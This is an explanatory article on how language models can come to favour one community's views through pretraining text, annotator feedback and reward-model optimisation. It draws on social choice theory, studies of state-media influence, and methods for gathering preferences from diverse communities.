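# Learning from many communities: how AI models can avoid serving one dominant bloc

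## How a language model takes on the preferences of people

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Users sometimes ask it questions that divide people, such as how to discipline a child, whether a joke about religion is acceptable, or what to say about a disputed border. The model's reply, even if it is a refusal, depends on whose words and judgments its developers used in training. Researchers who work on learning from many communities study how developers can draw on people who disagree without letting one group settle the answers for everyone. They combine machine learning with social choice, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

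### Where people's views enter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of human-written text and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. The text contains its writers' opinions, although nobody asks them what they want from an AI model. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pretrained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its text, including harmful and biased ones. A community therefore has little influence at this stage if it writes little or if developers collected little text in its language.

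Next, developers ask annotators, who are usually paid contractors, to judge the model's responses. These judgments make up the preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in unusual detail for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some prompts for the model to imitate. For about 33,000 other prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

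People can't rank everything a model might ever write, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is a function that gives each response a score. The usual way to fit it links scores to choices through a formula. If response y has a score g points higher than response z, then the predicted chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50 percent. With a lead of one point, the chance for the higher-scoring option is about 73 percent, and with a lead of two points it is about 88 percent. Developers adjust the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

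The last step changes the language model itself. A model's policy is how likely it is to give each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they still start from annotators' choices.

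Developers also write principles down in a constitution, or specification, which describes how a model should behave. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced training with a constitution in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used a short list of principles instead of human labels for harmful responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A model drafts a response, then revises it to fit a principle from the list. After several rounds, the final version becomes a training example. A feedback model then receives two responses and some of the principles, and its probability of picking one response over the other replaces an annotator's choice in the reward model's training data.

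In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a longer document explaining the values it wants its Claude models to have. It reported that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. The acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* show whose views entered the training this way: one primary author, four other main contributors, many more colleagues, several Claude models, and 17 named outside commenters, including a priest and a bishop. OpenAI has a larger group of writers. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the company's specification, dozens of people have written parts of it, and public feedback has led to many revisions. The post also acknowledges that models often work on questions that have no single moral answer everyone can accept.

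A constitution doesn't remove the problem of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still use judgment when two principles conflict. Far fewer people help write a constitution than help write the pretraining text, though each has far more say.

### Why disagreement counts as noise

The score in a reward model depends on the prompt and the response, not on who made the comparison. Suppose that 55 of 100 annotators prefer response y and 45 prefer response z. The best-fitting score for y is then about 0.2 points higher than the score for z. The difference would be the same if all 100 annotators shared one weak preference and each picked y 55 percent of the time, or if they were two groups with firm and opposite convictions. Developers can't use the fitted scores to distinguish these cases.

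Halpern and colleagues write that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same assumption in RLHF methods more formally: one correct reward function exists, and human choices reflect it apart from random error.

Annotators get tired, misread prompts and fall for confident wrong answers, and averaging over many people is a sensible way to reduce such errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both mistakes and disagreement under "label noise", but adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because an answer that one user finds thorough will seem too long to another.

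There is also some evidence that pooling works for everyday requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of annotators who produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original annotators did. In another test, the researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, slightly below the 72.4 percent for annotators whose choices the models had learned from. However, the second set of annotators came from the same vendors as the first, and nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, where one wouldn't expect communities to clash. The researchers say that inputs on which people disagree need more study.

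Two InstructGPT annotators agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time, while random choices would agree half the time. That figure alone doesn't show how many disagreements came from carelessness and how many from conviction. Because of cost, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so the data doesn't show where other annotators would have disagreed.

Whether dissent is an error depends partly on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. If annotators merely stand in for the designers, a label the designers would reject is a mistake, and it makes sense to average such mistakes out. But when developers want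 to learn what a community finds offensive, a split of 55 to 45 is the finding, and a method that keeps only the majority's verdict discards it.

InstructGPT's annotators acted as stand-ins for its researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and, as Coyne reports, used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring. Ouyang and colleagues said openly that they were aligning the model to their annotators' preferences and their own, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask. They also suggested that when a text affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. It is misleading to describe a model trained this way as matching "human values" in general.

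Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how to treat conflicting judgments from annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating a true label for each comparison and a reliability score for each annotator. This should help against careless work, but on contested questions it risks mistaking an annotator who steadily holds a minority view for an unreliable one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues instead that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or from real differences in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by questioning whether annotators always have a stable preference to record. If they don't, some apparent conflicts between people result from how the question was presented, not from a clash of values.

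### Communities, blocs and coalitions

To treat disagreement as more than noise, we need a term for the groups that disagree. A community is a group of people whose shared language, culture, faith, outlook or situation shapes what they want from a model. Tamil speakers, Catholics and people who care for a disabled relative are all communities in this sense. A person usually belongs to several.

A bloc is a community, or an alliance of communities, whose members share a preference and together influence the outcome. A community can be a bloc on one question but not on another. Tamil speakers probably all want a model that writes good Tamil, so they form a bloc on that question, but they may well disagree about arranged marriage. The members of a bloc don't need to know one another or coordinate. If thousands of annotators in different cities share an outlook, their choices have the same combined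 effect on the reward model as if they had agreed on them beforehand.

A coalition is any set of people or groups that could act together, by joining, leaving or voting as one. Two communities with opposite tastes can form a coalition if both would gain. Computer scientists also study coalitions among software agents, but those are a separate topic. The main worry about dominance is dominance by a bloc. This is called capture, and it means that a model's answers on contested questions follow one bloc's view far more than that bloc can fairly claim.

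### When majorities go in a circle

An obvious way to deal with disagreement is to let the majority decide. This works for two options but can fail with three, even if there are only three voters. Suppose they rank the responses x, y and z to a prompt as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z by the same margin. But voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so z beats x. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter ranks the three responses consistently. Whichever response the model gives, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

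In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever choice of voting rule escapes difficulties of this sort entirely. Take a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and ask four things of it:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
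- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, whatever they think of z.

By Arrow's theorem, only dictatorships meet all four demands. In a dictatorship, one person's strict preferences always become the collective preferences, no matter what the others want.

The theorem shows that no rule can meet every demand, but collective decisions are still possible. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual response is to relax the last demand, so that opinions about z may affect the order of x and y. Many reasonable rules then become available, but they can produce different results from identical ballots. In an example from the same paper, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known methods pick three different winners. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks the first option. A method that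 drops the narrowest majority in the circle picks the second, and the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, picks the third.

Language models are trained by minimising a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such functions act as implicit rules for combining preferences. A team that fits a single reward model to the choices of people who disagree has in effect picked a voting rule, often without discussing which one.

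### A hundred people and four answers

In a small example, a hundred people must decide how a model answers one contested question. They belong to three communities, A with 55 members, B with 30 and C with 15. Their favourite answers are a, b and c respectively, and a fourth answer, d, is a compromise. Everyone in a community ranks the answers the same way, so each community is also a bloc on this question.

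| Community | Members | First (utility 1) | Second (utility 0.6) | Third (utility 0.1) | Last (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | a | d | b | c |
| B | 30 | b | d | a | c |
| C | 15 | c | d | b | a |

The utilities measure how much an answer is worth to a person, so unlike rankings, they show how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. For a member of A, utility falls by 0.5 from d to b and by only 0.1 from b to c, yet an annotator who clicks on the better response in each pair records both preferences in the same way. The utilities also depend on the disputable assumption that 0.6 means as much to a member of C as to a member of A.

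Now put a to the vote against each of the other answers.

| Vote | For a | Against a |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55 (A) | 45 (B and C) |
| a against c | 85 (A and B) | 15 (C) |
| a against d | 55 (A) | 45 (B and C) |

Answer a wins every time. There is no circle here, so majority rule gives a clear result. If the developers follow it, the model will always answer a. The 55 members of A will then get their favourite answer and the 15 members of C will get the one they like least, even though all hundred people have d as their second choice.

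## What it means for one bloc to capture a model

Suppose 55 people in a hundred belong to community A, and a model always gives the answer that community prefers. Whether A has captured the model depends on how much say a 55 percent majority should have, so it helps to define capture more exactly before looking for cases.

### How to measure capture

The definition of capture refers to contested questions and to a bloc's fair claim. A question is contested if people who agree on the relevant facts still want different answers. Capture is judged by the model's answers, including refusals and omissions, not by its training data. A bloc can capture a model without planning to, because its members wrote most of the text or did most of the rating.

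Capture can be measured on a set of contested questions where a bloc wants a different answer from everyone else. If s is the bloc's share of the people the model serves, and m is the share of the model's replies that give the bloc's answer, then a simple proportional standard entitles the bloc to a share s of the replies, and its excess is m − s. Community A makes up 55% of the people served, so if the model always answers a, A's excess is 1 − 0.55, or 45 percentage points. Community C makes up 15%, so if the model always answered c, C's excess would be 85 points.

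Under majority rule, 55 votes out of 100 entitle A to the whole answer. This is reasonable for a single question, especially if the model can give only one answer. It is harder to defend if the three communities divide the same way on a hundred questions, because A then wins all of them and the other 45 people never get their favourite. No natural threshold marks where an excess becomes "far more" than a fair claim, either. Anyone who says that a bloc has captured a model should therefore say which population and which standard of fairness they mean.

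### What capture is not

A model is not captured when it sides with a majority that is right about a fact. Suppose 55 of the hundred people think the capital of Australia is Canberra and 45 think it is Sydney. A good model answers Canberra every time, and would do so even if only five people agreed, because the answer depends on evidence.

Many questions mix facts with choices of emphasis. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives an example from the war in Ukraine, where Russian media stress who controls a territory on the ground, while Ukrainian media stress the internationally recognised borders. A model could say only true things about an occupied town and still favour one side by always leading with that side's description.

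An imbalance in the training data counts as capture only if it changes the model's answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* presents a collection of 118 million articles in 114 languages from state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Such outlets account for up to 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. This is a good reason to check what models write in Uyghur, but it doesn't show that their answers favour a government. If much of the material were weather reports and football results, it might not affect answers to contested questions. A model trained on balanced data could also be captured, since all hundred people in the example could contribute equally to the data and the model might still always answer a.

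Developers may also openly choose to serve one audience. If a company sells a model to Catholic schools and says that it follows Catholic teaching, its answers about marriage will reflect one community's view, but people who want something else can use another model. But if the company sold the same model as a neutral assistant for everyone, Catholics would have a much larger say in its answers than their share of the users, and the other users wouldn't know.

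A company's choice of languages can have a similar effect without any announcement. YandexGPT, a Russian model, supports only Russian and English. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* suggests that it may therefore reflect the ideology of Russian texts more strongly than a model that supports more languages. Someone who chooses YandexGPT because it writes good Russian hasn't agreed to that ideology.

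### Three hard cases

If a religious community builds a model for its own members, outsiders have no claim on its answers, so the community as a whole can't capture it. A group within the community still could, for instance if the elders gave all the feedback and the younger members disagreed with them. If the town council then puts the same model on its public helpline, the model serves a different population, and answers that were fair for the community may mean that the community has captured the town's model.

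Government regulation is harder to classify. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. A company that complies is serving its market legally, and its users may well know about the rules. But the company didn't freely choose this audience or outlook, and users who want a different model may find it hard to get one. If the people the model serves disagree about a political question and the model stays silent because the government wants it to, its behaviour follows one party's preference. That counts as capture under the definition used here, even if the model never makes a false statement.

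If 95 percent of people hold a view and a model always gives it, the excess is only five points, so there is hardly any capture by the proportional standard. The other 5 percent may still have a complaint. The question might be whether employers should give them a day off for their religious festival, which affects them far more than anyone else. The InstructGPT paper suggests giving more weight to annotators from the affected minority in such cases. The same 5 percent might also lose on every question, year after year. The model could give the common view and mention that some people reject it, with little harm to the majority. In a country where the government controls the news, near-unanimous agreement may also result from that control.

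### Capture through text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed evidence on how a powerful institution can influence models through text. It reports six studies, most of them about China, where the state scripts some news articles that many outlets then repeat.

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a large open collection of training text from the web. The researchers compared its Chinese-language documents with known state-coordinated news, using runs of five words to detect similar text, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news appeared at about 41 times the rate of entries from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders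 or institutions, the match rate rose as high as 24 percent, so the overall share understates how much of the text about Chinese politics comes from the state.

Companies don't open their training data to researchers, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers gave the models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general web text. This suggests the models had seen the phrases many times in training.

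For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, whose weights Meta has made public, on state-coordinated news and compared its answers with those of the original model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so more exposure to Chinese doesn't explain the whole result. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, which share some of the small units of text that the model processes.

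The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models by asking them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers without knowing which was which and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern held when language models judged the answers, both for questions the researchers had written and for real users' questions from a collection called WildChat. It was stronger in larger models and also appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea.

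The sixth study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. The researchers asked models about each country's politics both in that language and in English. Where the press had little freedom, the models' local-language answers were more favourable to the government than their English answers. Where the press was free, there was little difference, and sometimes the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

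Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment directly tests cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text and observed the result. The search of CulturaX and the phrase-completion test show that state-coordinated text is present, but not what effect it has. The comparisons between languages and between countries are correlational. Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides the share of state news. For instance, some writers avoid criticising the government because it is dangerous, and some sincerely support it. Companies may also use different annotators or moderation policies for different languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that such influences are hard to separate when outsiders can't inspect how a company trained its model.

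It's unclear from the experiment how large the effect is in commercial models. Continued pretraining puts the state-coordinated documents at the end of pretraining, where they may have more influence than if they were scattered through a large body of other text. Commercial models also go through feedback training afterwards, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. English isn't a neutral baseline, so a gap between the answers in two languages doesn't show which answer is fairer, and a model that praised a government equally in both languages would show no gap.

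The commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has persisted. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more the answers in the local language tended to favour the government compared with those in English (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases, but they completed more of the general web phrases too. Among the nine models compared, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. Good Authority describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries that shows the same relationship between media freedom and answers. These tests follow up the original work and are not independent checks of it.

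The studies make a strong case that a government can influence models made by companies it doesn't regulate, perhaps without even trying to. Deliberately flooding the web with text for models to learn from is a separate danger. But the studies don't establish that the Chinese government has captured American models. The human ratings show how often the Chinese-language answer was the more favourable one, not how favourable it was. To establish capture, researchers would also need to know what Chinese speakers want from a model, including those in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere who have no reason to accept Beijing's view.

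Readers of a state newspaper usually know who publishes it, but users of a model don't see where its answer came from. Brandon Stewart, another of the paper's authors, told Princeton SPIA that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Text can also influence answers after training, because many systems search for documents and give them to the model before it replies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that a model's answers in different languages diverge more when those documents come from state media aimed at foreigners.

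### Capture through feedback

Even if the pretraining text were balanced, the choice of annotators could still tilt the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this by training separate models on feedback from different social groups. Each of 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each response, and their scores differed in 85 percent of cases.

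Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement within the groups on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Groups such as women or conservatives therefore lean in a certain direction on these questions, but they are not blocs with a single view.

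The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The differences appeared only in the quality that participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness. A skewed group of annotators can therefore change one quality of a model's answers without clearly affecting others.

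The experiment shows that the choice of annotators matters, but a higher score doesn't prove that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'. Ali and colleagues also compared models trained entirely on one group with models trained entirely on another, so their results don't show whose preferences a model would follow when a majority and a minority contribute to the same data.

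How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's verdict for each response. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, which may be partly due to a shortage of data, since raters fully agreed on only about one response in seven. A shortage is less likely to explain why majority voting did worse than keeping every rating. Averaging also leaves one label per response, but it still reflects the dissenting ratings that a majority verdict discards, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229.

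In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, which developers build from feedback, on questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the real answers of 60 social groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

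The quality of the match depended mostly on the reward model. On a second set of opinions, gathered from people in many countries as they talked with language models, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models tended to rank the social groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings (1 would mean identical rankings). The rankings were most alike for income groups, at 0.91, and hardly alike at all for citizens and non-citizens, at 0.05. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were matched less well. If most reward models match the same groups badly, switching from one model to another won't help those groups.

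This doesn't show that the reward models favour the political opinions of less educated Southerners. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce an even spread of percentages, which would match whichever group was most divided without favouring anyone's view. Elle's models are also fairly old, since most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024. Choosing a survey answer is also different from judging a long reply. Elle tried three ways of telling a reward model to judge as a member of a given group would, and none reliably improved the match with that group. Developers therefore can't assume that a short instruction will correct a tilt in the reward model.

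### How a small lead becomes near-total dominance

How far a small tilt in the reward shifts the finished model depends on the penalty for moving away from the original policy. Let β stand for the strength of the optimisation, so that a large β means a weak penalty. Halpern and colleagues give the result for the ideal case in which training finds the best policy, the one with the highest average reward after the penalty. The probability of a response y is then proportional to

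(original probability of y) × e^(β × reward of y).

The exponential comes from the penalty, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the reward minus (1/β) × log(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

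If the model in the earlier example of a hundred people chooses only between a and b, the 55 to 45 split again puts a about 0.2 points ahead. The table shows how often the trained model answers a, depending on how strong the optimisation is and how often the original model answered a.

| β | Original model answers a 10% of the time | Original model answers a 50% of the time | Original model answers a 90% of the time |
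|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 5 | 23% | 73% | 96% |
| 10 | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, when β is 1, the model gives answer a 55 percent of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. When β is 20, it gives answer a 98 percent of the time, although nobody's preference has changed. By the proportional standard, community A's excess has grown from zero to 43 points. Ali and colleagues, citing work by Xiao and others, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a model disregards minority preferences. The training method MaxMin-RLHF is meant to prevent this by protecting the group that the model serves worst.

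The other two columns show how text and feedback combine. Pretraining largely determines the original probabilities. If it already favours *a*, even mild optimisation leaves *b* with almost no chance, but if it favours *b*, *a* takes over only when the optimisation is strong. A bloc that dominates both the text and the feedback has an advantage at each stage, and the formula multiplies these advantages.

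The size of the lead matters as well as its direction. Elle argues that two reward models produce the same trained model if they rank responses in the same order. According to the formula, this holds only when optimisation is extremely strong. Otherwise, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Developers can also enlarge a lead before training begins. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace annotators' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice, so a split of 55 to 45 is recorded as a clear win for a.

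Preference collapse is capture only when the one answer the model still gives is a single bloc's favourite. If the model always gave the compromise d, the variety would disappear, but no community would get its favourite.

Real training doesn't match the formula exactly, because it stops before reaching the ideal policy and because changing one answer affects others. Zhang and others, cited by Ali and colleagues, compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variation in the models' preferences. Preference collapse could explain this, but so could narrow pretraining text or written principles that rule out some of the answers people want.

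## Gathering data and principles from many communities

Asking more kinds of people for feedback may do very little on its own to help a model serve more communities. Suppose a developer consults all hundred people in the earlier example, but the original model nearly always writes a or b, so people compare only those two answers. The 55 members of A choose a. The 30 members of B choose b, and so do the 15 members of C, because b is their third choice and a is their last. The data then shows 45 supporters of b, but not that 15 of them would much rather have c, or that d is everyone's second choice.

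Whom developers ask matters, but so do the responses people choose between, the number of questions each person answers, and who controls the data and its use.

### Whom developers ask

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to gather preferences from a wider public. About 1,500 people talked with language models, often about values, and chose between the responses. PRISM records who made each choice, so researchers can compare groups. But 99 percent of the comparisons are in English, and only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so researchers can't compare two people's judgments of the same responses.

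In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, Community Alignment. They collected Community Alignment at Meta and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
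| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

A data-labelling platform supplied the annotators for Community Alignment and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They picked the best of four responses, wrote a follow-up message and chose again, for two to four turns. For 44 percent of the comparisons, they also explained their choice in their own words. One annotator liked a reply about parenting because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace. An explanation like this helps to distinguish a difference in values from a dislike of long answers.

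The dataset still leaves out many communities. None of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Hindi is the only Indian language included besides English, so a Tamil speaker could take part only in another language. The researchers balanced part of the sample by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by religion or region, so they avoid calling it representative. Balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity also doesn't guarantee a balance of outlooks, because people of the same gender or ethnicity often disagree, as Ali and colleagues found with their toxicity ratings.

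Annotators may also hide their disagreement. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) draws on studies of data workers who face heavy workloads and strict quality checks. These workers tend to give the answers they think the client wants instead of their own. A company could therefore hire people from twenty countries and still collect answers close to its own opinions. The risk is probably greatest when a company hires annotators for agreeing with its staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

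### Which responses people choose between

Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' responses differ enough to reveal people's values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

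The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, in a local language. Each prompt came with four responses. The researchers had edited three by hand so that two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. The fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

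A choice counted as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension was the average of these numbers, excluding any choices of the default reply. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

Next, 21 leading models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which values their answers expressed. On the hand-edited responses, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional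 and survival values.

The study's design may explain some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models. A model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, but a person's score depends on at most 20 choices, and only about 70 percent of the prompts concerned these two dimensions. With so few choices, even people who clicked at random would get scores scattered around the middle. But chance doesn't explain why the models' scores fall so far to one side, which is the problem for anyone collecting feedback.

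Developers usually collect candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. At the normal setting, on average, only 15 percent of four-response sets contained a traditional response, and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording while expressing the same values.

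The arithmetic of independent draws shows why simply collecting more responses is a poor solution. If a model gives a traditional response 4 percent of the time, the chance that four draws include at least one is

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15 percent.

A developer would need to draw 23 replies to raise that chance to 60 percent, and few annotators would read that many replies to a request for travel tips.

Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

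1. The developer gives a single model the user's prompt and asks it for four responses at once, with an instruction that they should represent diverse values.
2. The model writes the first response, then writes each later one with the earlier ones in view, so it is less likely to repeat a type it has already used.
3. An annotator reads the set and picks a favourite.
4. The developer records that the favourite beat each of the other responses.

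With this method, 60 percent of the sets contained a traditional response and 53 percent a survival-oriented one, although the instruction named neither value. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, the researchers combined three responses written this way with one default response.

They also tested whether better sets of responses lead to better learning. They paired prompts from PRISM with three kinds of responses: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o served as the annotator and always chose the response closer to a given value. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value, using one method that only showed the model examples and three that retrained it.

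Models retrained on ordinary draws, even draws from 21 models, beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. Models retrained on negatively correlated responses beat them about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The gains appeared for all four values, including the two that models already favour. Giving one model a better instruction worked better than pooling 21 models, which makes sense if all 21 lean the same way.

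The researchers used GPT-4o both to choose the preferred responses and to score the retrained models, so the models benefited from matching any quirk in its idea of "traditional". They defend this choice as a way to isolate the effect of the candidate responses. The experiment shows that training on ordinary data can miss a preference even when the annotator is perfectly consistent. No religious Brazilians judged the retrained model, so the experiment didn't test whether they would like it better.

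Negatively correlated sampling also depends on which values the model can portray accurately. Zhang and colleagues believe that models have learned about many values but express only some by default. This is plausible for broad differences that people have written about a great deal, such as faith versus secularism. For a small community with little text online, the model may produce an outsider's caricature, and the community's members will then have to choose between that and three answers meant for other people.

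### How many questions each person answers

Suppose the responses are varied enough, and a developer asks a hundred people to choose between two of them, y and z. Fifty choose y and fifty choose z. The people might all be indifferent and have chosen effectively at random, in which case it hardly matters which response the model gives. Or half might firmly want y and the other half z, in which case always giving y lets down fifty people, and a compromise might be worth looking for.

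If each person answers once, these two populations produce the same data. A second question separates them, as the expected results show.

| Answers over two rounds | 100 indifferent people | 50 firm supporters of y and 50 of z |
|---|---|---|
| y both times | 25 | 50 |
| z both times | 25 | 50 |
| One of each | 50 | 0 |

The developer must know which two answers came from the same person. If someone removes the annotators' identities and pools the answers, both columns again show a hundred votes for y and a hundred for z.

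Asking the same question twice is awkward because people remember their answers. A developer could instead ask two related questions, such as one about comforting a mourner and another about planning a funeral, and offer a religious and a secular reply to each. If people were indifferent, their answers to the two questions would be unrelated, while in the divided population each person's answers would mostly match. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in a population, under mild conditions on how those preferences are structured.

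A single comparison can also hide which response is better on average. Suppose 40 people favour y by 3.9 points and 60 favour z by 1.5 points, and that people choose according to the usual formula linking scores to choices. The first group picks y about 98 percent of the time, giving it roughly 39 votes, and the second picks y about 18 percent of the time, adding about 11. As with the indifferent population, y gets 50 votes out of 100, but here it is ahead by an average of 0.66 points. The formula flattens out at high scores, so the strong preference of the 40 has little extra effect on the vote. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* points out that the vote and the average can even favour different options.

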